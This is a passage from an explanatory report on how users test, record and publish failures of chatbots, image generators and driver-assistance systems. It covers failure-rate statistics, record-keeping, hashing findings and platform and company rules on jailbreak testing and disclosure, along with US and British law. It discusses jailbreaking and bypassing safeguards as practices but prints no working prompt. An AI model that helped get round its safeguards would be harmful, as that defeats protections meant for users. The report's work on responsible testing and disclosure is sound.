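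Even a report that names the product may not identify which system failed. AI developers told Longpre and colleagues that one model can come in several versions and modes, and that people reach it through a website, a developer interface or another company's product. To fix a flaw, a developer needs to know the version, how the user reached it and where the user was, since local laws can matter. Most of the reporting forms in the study asked only for the model's name or left users to give the other details in a free-text box.

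### Counting failures

Since a chatbot's answers vary, one bad answer shows that a failure can happen but not how often. Suppose the man asks about ibuprofen in 50 new conversations and gets the dangerous answer three times. His best estimate of the failure rate is 3/50, or 6%. The uncertainty is large, and a standard way to calculate it is the Wilson interval. If *f* is the share of tries that failed and *n* is the number of tries, the limits for 95% confidence are:

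(*f* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96

With three failures in 50 tries (*f* = 0.06, *n* = 50), the interval runs from about 2% to 16%, so the chatbot might fail as few as one patient in 50 or as many as one in six. With 60 failures in 1,000 tries, the estimate would still be 6%, but the interval would narrow to about 5% to 8%.

A user who sees no failures in 50 tries still cannot call the chatbot safe. A chatbot that fails 6% of the time has about a 4.5% chance of producing no failures in 50 tries (0.94^50). When there are no failures, dividing three by the number of tries gives a rough upper limit for the failure rate, which here is 6%.

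The same caution applies to a company that says it has fixed the problem. Suppose the man got three dangerous answers in 50 tries, and the company then gets none in 50. If nothing had changed and the three failures fell at random among the 100 tries, all three would be among his 50 about 12% of the time. The company would need a longer test to show that its fix worked.

These calculations hold only if the user started a new conversation for each try and counted every try. Many people post only the worst answer they got. A model that fails 1% of the time will fail at least once in 100 tries about 63% of the time, so a patient tester can usually get a shocking screenshot. A tester who stops at the first failure and divides one by the number of tries will report, on average, a rate of about 4.7%, nearly five times the true rate. To avoid this bias, testers should decide beforehand how many times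 to ask.

Selective posting can mislead readers even if every user is honest. If 1,000 people each ask once and the model fails 1% of the time, about ten will get a bad answer. Those ten are the most likely to post, so readers may see ten failures and no successes. The viral photos of Obama and McConnell similarly exaggerated Twitter's cropping bias.

A low rate can still mean many dangerous answers. If people ask a chatbot a million health questions a day and it gives a dangerous answer to one in 10,000, it gives 100 dangerous answers a day. Someone who tried 50 questions would miss the problem 99.5% of the time, and it would take about 30,000 tries without a dangerous answer to rule out a rate that high. For the ibuprofen question, the daily total depends on how many patients on warfarin ask it. If 1,000 did so each day, the man's result would suggest 60 dangerous answers a day, with a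 plausible range of roughly 20 to 160.

### What to write down

Most of these disputes would have been shorter if the tester had kept a fuller record.

| Item | What the record should contain | Doubt it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The exact model or software, and the app, website or vehicle that ran it | The tester used a different product |
| Date | The day and time of each try, and the country | The company has since changed the model |
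| Settings | Saved instructions, memory, web search, and anything the tester altered | Something hidden caused the failure |
| Full log | Every message from the start, or uncut film, including the successes | Earlier messages steered the answer, or the tester cut the film |
| Number of tries | How many the tester planned, ran and counted as failures, and by what rule | The tester posted only the worst result |

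A film of a car should also show the pedals and the display. Rosenbluth's drill and NBC's rockets would both be listed under settings, and if they had been described honestly there, viewers would have known how little the films proved.

A dishonest tester can invent a log as easily as a screenshot, but a detailed log gives other people more to check, and a false one is more likely to contradict itself or the company's data. Some chatbots let users share a link to a conversation on the company's website. The linked page is harder to fake than an image, although it may leave out saved instructions.

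### Proof without the recipe

If publishing the full record would help others cause harm, the finder can give it to an independent checker and publish only the result. The checker runs the prompt a set number of times on the same version of the model, decides which answers count as failures, and looks for hidden settings. She might announce that the model gave dangerous answers in 14 of 50 tries on a particular date, without describing the prompt. Readers have to trust her, so it matters that neither the finder nor the company pays her to reach a particular result. A check like this could have shown whether Pliny's disputed screenshots came from Fable 5.

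A finder who has no checker yet can publish a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of the record. A program such as SHA-256 turns any file into a string of 64 letters and digits. The same file always produces the same string, but changing even one comma produces a different one. No publicly known method makes it practical to reconstruct a file from its SHA-256 fingerprint or to create a second file with the same fingerprint. The finder posts the string somewhere with a date he can't alter and keeps the file private. When he later shows the file to a checker or the public, anyone can compute its fingerprint again and see that it matches the posted one.

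If a file matches a fingerprint that a user posted earlier, the file existed by the posting date and nobody has changed it since, but the conversation it records could still be invented. A user can also post fingerprints of 20 different claims and reveal only the one that turns out to be right, so readers should ask how many he posted.

If the file contained only a short, plain question, a stranger could compute the fingerprints of thousands of likely questions until one matched. The finder can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before fingerprinting it. He can also put the prompts in one file and the dates, settings and counts in another, and fingerprint each with a different random string. He could then reveal when and how often he tested the model without revealing the prompts.

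Once the company behind a hosted model blocks a prompt, nobody outside can repeat the test, so the finder should post the fingerprint first and have the checker run the prompt before the fix arrives. This shouldn't delay reporting a dangerous flaw to the company, since a checker needs only an hour or two for 50 tries and can run them the same day.

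## What platforms, AI companies and the law allow

A user with good evidence of a failure may not be free to publish it, and may have broken a rule or a law by collecting it. The site that hosts the post decides whether it stays up. The AI company may forbid the test and close the tester's account. Criminal law forbids a few tests regardless of what the tester meant to prove.

### YouTube, TikTok and X

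YouTube's *Harmful or dangerous content policy* bans videos that encourage "dangerous or illegal activities that risk serious physical harm or death". The ban covers adults risking serious injury, particularly if a viewer could copy them, and anything that endangers minors. It also covers driving that creates an imminent risk of serious injury or death to the driver or anyone else.

YouTube makes exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic material and for material in the public interest. For example, it may allow footage of dangerous driving or crashes "in controlled environments" that teaches viewers about vehicle safety features, which is close to product testing. Anyone who posts a dangerous act has to supply context, such as the injuries it can cause or the precautions it requires, and YouTube warns that "Don't try this at home" is not enough. The rules also apply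 to links, so a creator can't send viewers to another site for instructions that are banned in the video. A first violation usually brings a warning, and three strikes within 90 days can end a channel.

TikTok focuses more on imitation. It removes videos of activities "likely to be imitated and that could cause significant physical harm", such as broken bones, burns or concussion. It bans showing "risky driving" and keeps videos of milder dangers away from under-18s and out of its main recommendation feed. Professionals may show stunts, and documentary and educational material may cover dangerous activities "unless it enables copycat behavior". The guidelines quoted here took effect in September 2025 and are reproduced in TikTok's *Terms of Service Report* (2026), which the company filed with California's attorney general. A policy tracker's entry, *Community Guidelines* (2026), records TikTok's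 notice that a new version would replace them on 24 September 2026, so the current wording may differ.

X has no general rule against dangerous stunts in its overview of the X Rules or its more detailed policies. X's *Violent Content* (2025) lets users post graphic footage of accidents behind a content warning. Even excessively gory footage may stay up if it has a warning and concerns a newsworthy event, raises awareness or calls for political action. But X's *Illegal and Regulated Behaviors* (2025) bans "step-by-step instructions" for making a lethal weapon or stealing other people's property.

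An ordinary user can't count on X to excuse a post that breaks its rules. X's *Our approach to policy development and enforcement philosophy* lists newsworthiness and legitimate public interest among the factors the company considers, but its published criteria for the public-interest exception cover only prominent accounts belonging to officials, candidates and political parties. X might therefore leave a senator's post up behind a notice, but the exception wouldn't protect the same post from an ordinary user.

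The platforms also treat intent differently. YouTube bans theft tutorials posted with "the express intent to steal physical goods or get something for free". Someone who wanted to warn Kia owners by showing how thieves start the cars could argue that the ban doesn't apply. On X, the same steps appear to break the rule whatever the motive. X's approach fits the evidence on imitation better, because a thief can learn just as easily from a video meant as a warning. YouTube's approach leaves more room for consumer advice, but its moderators have to guess why somebody posted a video.

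### The videos YouTube removed

In August 2022 YouTube took down at least three of the videos in which Tesla owners tested their cars on children. A spokeswoman told McFarland that the company did not allow content showing or encouraging "minors in harmful situations that may lead to injury". Carmine Cupani, who had two videos removed, called them harmless and appealed, as did Omar Qazi. Cupani also pointed to a video still on the site in which children seemed to jump between buildings. YouTube did not respond to that criticism.

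Cupani suspected a business motive, though he said he wasn't certain. Alphabet owns YouTube and Waymo, and the removed videos had defended a possible competitor of Waymo's. A Waymo spokesman said the company had no part in the decision. The presence of children in the removed videos is a simpler explanation, since YouTube left up Jon Herrity's video, which used a stuffed mannequin.

YouTube removed the videos because making them was dangerous, regardless of whether the tests were accurate or the cars had stopped. Removal could not undo that danger, and Qazi's video had already been public for days. The removals may have discouraged other parents from doing the same, but nobody has measured whether they did. YouTube's current policy also covers adults who risk serious harm, so a video with an adult volunteer in the car's path could violate it too.

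### GitHub and the Exchange exploit

In March 2021 attackers were breaking into servers that ran Microsoft Exchange, an email system. Vice's *Researcher Publishes Code to Exploit Microsoft Exchange Vulnerabilities on GitHub* cites estimates of at least 30,000 compromised servers in the United States and hundreds of thousands worldwide. Microsoft had released a fix on 2 March. About a week later a security researcher, Nguyen Jang, posted proof-of-concept attack code on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The code was dangerous only because of what readers might do with it, and GitHub removed it within hours.

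GitHub removed a researcher's exploit code for Microsoft's Exchange Server, a decision that looked self-interested because Microsoft owns GitHub. CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher’s Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate* describes an immediate dispute over when researchers should hold back exploits and how sites like GitHub should govern them. GitHub said it removed the code because attackers were exploiting the recently disclosed flaw. Critics replied that a fix was available and that GitHub had left up similar code for flaws in other companies' products. In *ProxyLogon PoC becomes a game of whack-a-mole* (2021), Malwarebytes expressed some sympathy with Microsoft because tens of thousands of servers still lacked the fix.

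The security company Tenable objected in *GitHub’s Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* that the removal hurt defenders, who could no longer study the code on GitHub, while attackers carried on without it. Defenders do use such code to check their own systems and write rules for detecting attacks. But Tenable's argument applies best to attackers who already had an exploit. Less skilled attackers might have been waiting for somebody to publish one, and the removal could have delayed them even if copies were circulating elsewhere. There is no count of attacks with and without the code that would settle this.

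GitHub asked security researchers for comments in April and revised its policy in June 2021, as G5 Cyber Security's *GitHub’s new policies allow removal of PoC exploits used in attacks* recounts. The new policy expressly allows research on vulnerabilities and exploits, including code that both attackers and defenders can use, and GitHub said it would assume good intentions behind such projects. It kept the power to intervene when attackers are using GitHub itself to deliver an exploit or malware in an ongoing campaign. In those cases it would normally put the code behind a login first and remove it only as a last resort, and the owner could appeal.

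Under that wording, Jang's code might well have stayed up, since GitHub never showed that attackers were downloading it from the site. The revision gives researchers more protection than GitHub gave Jang. It also means the same file can be acceptable before an attack, restricted during it and acceptable again afterwards. YouTube, TikTok and X have no comparable rule for exploit code.

### What AI companies let users test

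The warfarin patient breaks no rule against jailbreaking when he asks about ibuprofen 50 times, because he doesn't bypass any safeguards. But he could break OpenAI's terms, which forbid users to extract output automatically, if he wrote a script to put the question to ChatGPT. The developer interface is meant for scripts, but it lacks some of the app's protections. He can avoid both problems by typing the question into the app 50 times, though few people would type it 1,000 times.

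The rules matter more to someone who tries to defeat a safeguard, because all four companies compared here forbid doing so without permission. The wording in this table from OpenAI, Google and xAI dates from 2024 and 2025, and companies often revise such terms.

| Company | What it forbids | What it exempts | When testers may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bypassing "protective measures or safety mitigations" | Testing that OpenAI supports; its earlier usage policies also exempted research that followed its publication policy | Its security programme allows publication, but its weapons bounties require secrecy |
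| Anthropic | Bypassing safeguards to get harmful output | Testing that Anthropic has authorised | For vulnerabilities, after Anthropic confirms in writing |
| Google | Jailbreaking and other adversarial prompting | Its own safety and bug-testing programmes; it may also excuse educational or scientific work | Its AI bounty allows publication but excludes prompts that only produce forbidden content |
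| xAI | Getting around safeguards | Official test teams and people with the company's blessing | It has no disclosure programme that covers jailbreaks |

In a comparison of reporting systems, Longpre and colleagues found that OpenAI's security programme allows public disclosure, but its form for reporting harmful content has no such provision. A researcher's right to publish can therefore depend on which channel she uses. Google defines four kinds of prompt attack and accepts three in its bounty programme. It sends reports of the fourth, which produces content that breaks its policies, to a separate channel.

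Good-faith protection is a promise or legal rule that shields careful testers from bans, lawsuits or prosecution. Anthropic's promise is the most detailed. Under its May 2026 bounty terms, the company will not take legal action over research that follows its rules. Testers must do no more than is needed to prove the flaw, stay out of other people's accounts, and keep no data. They must not threaten to publish irresponsibly or demand money as a condition of disclosure. Anthropic also promises never to stop testers from reporting a similar vulnerability to another company, which partly addresses the problem of one flaw affecting many products.

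That promise has gaps. Anthropic alone decides whether she acted in good faith, and it promises not to sue her but doesn't promise to keep her account open. It also invites people to email it jailbreaks but places jailbreaks outside the programme, so it is unclear whether the legal protection covers people who send them. An earlier Anthropic disclosure programme (2026), which the company merged into the bounty that month, excluded "adversarial testing of our models", but the new terms dropped that phrase.

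Testers risk having their accounts banned. In January 2024 the scientist Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen described how the image generator Midjourney produced near copies of film stills. Midjourney banned Southen after he reported his first results, and banned him again when he opened another account to continue. In September 2024 OpenAI emailed some users who had asked its new o1 model about its hidden reasoning, warning them that they could lose access. One recipient, who managed a bounty programme for AI flaws at Mozilla, said the warnings hindered safety testing. These cases don't show how often companies ban careful testers. Companies publish no such figures, and many bans will have been justified.

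Shayne Longpre and others proposed in March 2024 that AI companies promise not to sue or ban good-faith testers, and more than 350 people signed an open letter in support. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for many companies, published a standard pledge for AI research. A company that adopts it agrees to treat such research as authorised, not to sue over it, and to waive terms that would forbid it. The pledge is voluntary, and a company that ignores reports has little reason to adopt it.

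A company can also sue over breaches of its terms. In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had criticised hate speech on the site, partly for collecting posts automatically in breach of X's terms. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024 and found that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. X appealed. A lone user without the Center's lawyers and donors might have deleted the research after the first legal letter.

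### Tests on the road

A promise from Tesla or YouTube could not protect a driver from prosecution. California defines reckless driving as driving with wilful or wanton disregard for the safety of people or property. The offence doesn't require a crash, applies in parking facilities open to the public as well as on roads, and is punishable by up to 90 days in jail. Britain's offence of dangerous driving also applies in public places and doesn't require an injury.

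A person using a driver-assistance system like Autopilot is still legally the driver. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light near Los Angeles and killed two people in another car. Prosecutors charged the man at the wheel, Kevin Aziz Riad, with vehicular manslaughter. He pleaded no contest, and a court gave him two years' probation in 2023. Aziz Riad was not testing the system, but someone who deliberately let a car approach a junction where it had failed before would find it harder to call a crash an accident, and a published video could help the prosecution.

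### Sexual images

Child sexual abuse material is the clearest case in which good intentions may not help. US federal law covers computer-made images that are indistinguishable from photographs of real children. People accused of possession have a narrow defence if they had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, without showing them to anyone else. That defence doesn't cover making an image. A user who gets an image generator to produce such an image to prove that its safeguards fail could therefore commit a serious crime before telling anyone.

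Courts have not fully settled how the law applies to AI-generated obscene images of children. In February 2025, a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a possession charge against a man accused of generating such images, holding that the Constitution protected private possession at home of obscene material that depicted no real child. Prosecutors appealed the dismissal. The judge let the charges of producing and distributing the images stand, so the ruling offers little protection to testers who generate them.

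British law also makes it a crime to create such an image if it looks like a photograph, even if the child doesn't exist. This kept developers and child-protection groups from testing whether a model could produce one. In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI companies and organisations such as the Internet Watch Foundation to run these tests under strict conditions. Approved testers would work under supervision, and ordinary users would still be barred from running the tests.

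A user who gets such an image by accident needs immediate advice, but Longpre and colleagues found guidance on this material in only one of the 12 reporting systems they studied, the AI Incident Database. The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forms had none, so a user who followed the usual instruction to attach a screenshot could worsen the legal problem.

The law on sexual images of adults has also become stricter. The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish certain intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The offence excludes images on matters of public concern, but a tester would be unwise to rely on that exclusion when a description would do. In early 2026, after the wave of Grok images, Britain brought into force a law that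 makes it a crime to create or request such images of adults without their consent. The Reuters journalists who tested Grok avoided this problem because everyone in their pictures had agreed.

### Hacking and copyright law

Testing an AI agent can involve getting into a computer system, which can fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law. In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the act for good-faith security research. To qualify, the researcher must be testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw, must try to avoid harming anyone, and must use the findings mainly to make that kind of product safer. The department added that calling something research does not excuse a person who looks for flaws to extort money. It also told prosecutors not to charge people merely for breaking a website's terms of service.

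This policy is for federal prosecutors, and the Justice Department can withdraw it. It doesn't bind the states or stop a company from suing. Because it focuses on security flaws, it may not cover tests for bias or dangerous advice, though asking a chatbot ordinary questions through one's own account is unlikely to count as hacking anyway.

Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act creates another legal risk for researchers because it forbids breaking digital locks that protect copyrighted works. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress decides which exceptions to allow. Security research already had an exception, and some researchers asked for another to cover testing AI systems for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Justice Department's computer-crime section supported the idea.

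In October 2024, on the advice of the Copyright Office, the Librarian of Congress refused to make an exception for AI testing to the ban on breaking digital locks. The Office took the researchers' concerns seriously but thought their problems came mostly from companies' terms, account bans and limits on use, which an exception could not change. It also doubted that many common tests, such as entering an unusual prompt, broke a digital lock. The refusal therefore did not make AI testing illegal, but it left testers dependent on promises from the companies they were testing, at least until the next round of decisions, due in 2027.

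Other countries have started to protect security researchers by law. In December 2025 Portugal exempted good-faith security research from its cybercrime law if, among other conditions, researchers promptly report the flaw and don't seek to profit from it beyond their normal pay. The same month a British minister said the government would add a defence for researchers to the Computer Misuse Act of 1990. Both changes concern security, so they would protect someone who hijacks an agent in a controlled test more than someone who finds that a chatbot gives bad medical advice.

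### Four posts

The next table applies the written rules to four typical posts. Moderators' actual decisions may differ, as Cupani's complaint about the jumping children suggests.

| Post | YouTube | TikTok | X | AI companies and the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dashcam clip of a failure the driver did not stage | Probably allowed, more safely with an explanation of the danger | Probably allowed as documentary material if it doesn't encourage copying | Allowed, with a warning if it shows serious injury | Usually lawful to post, but it may show that the driver wasn't paying attention |
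| Staged road test | Allowed in a controlled setting with educational context; likely removal if it puts people at serious risk | Likely removal for an amateur's risky driving; more room for professionals | No general rule against it | Possible reckless driving on an open road, even if nobody is hurt |
| Chatbot transcript with the prompt and dangerous details removed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | No problem if the user asked an ordinary question; a breach of terms if the user bypassed a safeguard without permission |
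| Working jailbreak prompt | Unclear, and depends partly on intent | No clear rule unless the post includes banned instructions | No clear rule unless the post includes banned instructions | A breach of terms if the user tested it without permission; possible criminal liability if it helps someone commit a crime |

The platforms' rules differ most on the staged road test. YouTube considers the setting and the explanation, while TikTok considers whether the participants are professionals. X would apparently allow a video of an amateur driving at a neighbour if nothing else in it broke a rule. A tester whose video YouTube removes could post it on X, much as the car-theft videos seem to have moved from TikTok to Instagram.

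All three platforms ban instructions for making weapons, so they should remove a screenshot in which a chatbot gives such instructions. None clearly bans posting a working jailbreak, the prompt that would let every reader obtain those instructions privately. YouTube's ban on hacking tutorials comes closest, but it applies to people who intend "to steal credentials, compromise personal data, or cause serious harm to others", and someone who posts a jailbreak as a warning can deny any such intent. A platform may therefore delete the evidence of what the chatbot produced and leave up the prompt that produced it.

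A few rules distinguish demonstrations from instructions. X's bans on weapon and theft instructions depend on whether a post gives the steps. TikTok bans suicide instructions but allows educational material about suicide. If that material includes detailed descriptions, TikTok keeps it from under-18s and out of the main feed.

AI companies' terms mostly don't distinguish between ways of disclosing a failure, because they restrict testing as well as publication. A researcher who bypasses a safeguard without permission breaks the same term whether they tell only the developer and delete the prompt or post it to a million followers. The company can treat these cases differently, but its terms seldom commit it to doing so. Anthropic's bounty terms require the same written confirmation before someone publishes a careful demonstration as before they publish instructions for reproducing the failure.

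Platforms could close the gap by applying the same rules to a working prompt as to the instructions it produces, and allowing the prompt once the affected developers have blocked it. GitHub's revised policy shows that a site can judge the same file differently as circumstances change. Moderators would need to know whether a prompt still works, and an independent checker could tell them. They could not safely rely on the developer, who might claim that a blocked prompt still works to get an embarrassing post removed.
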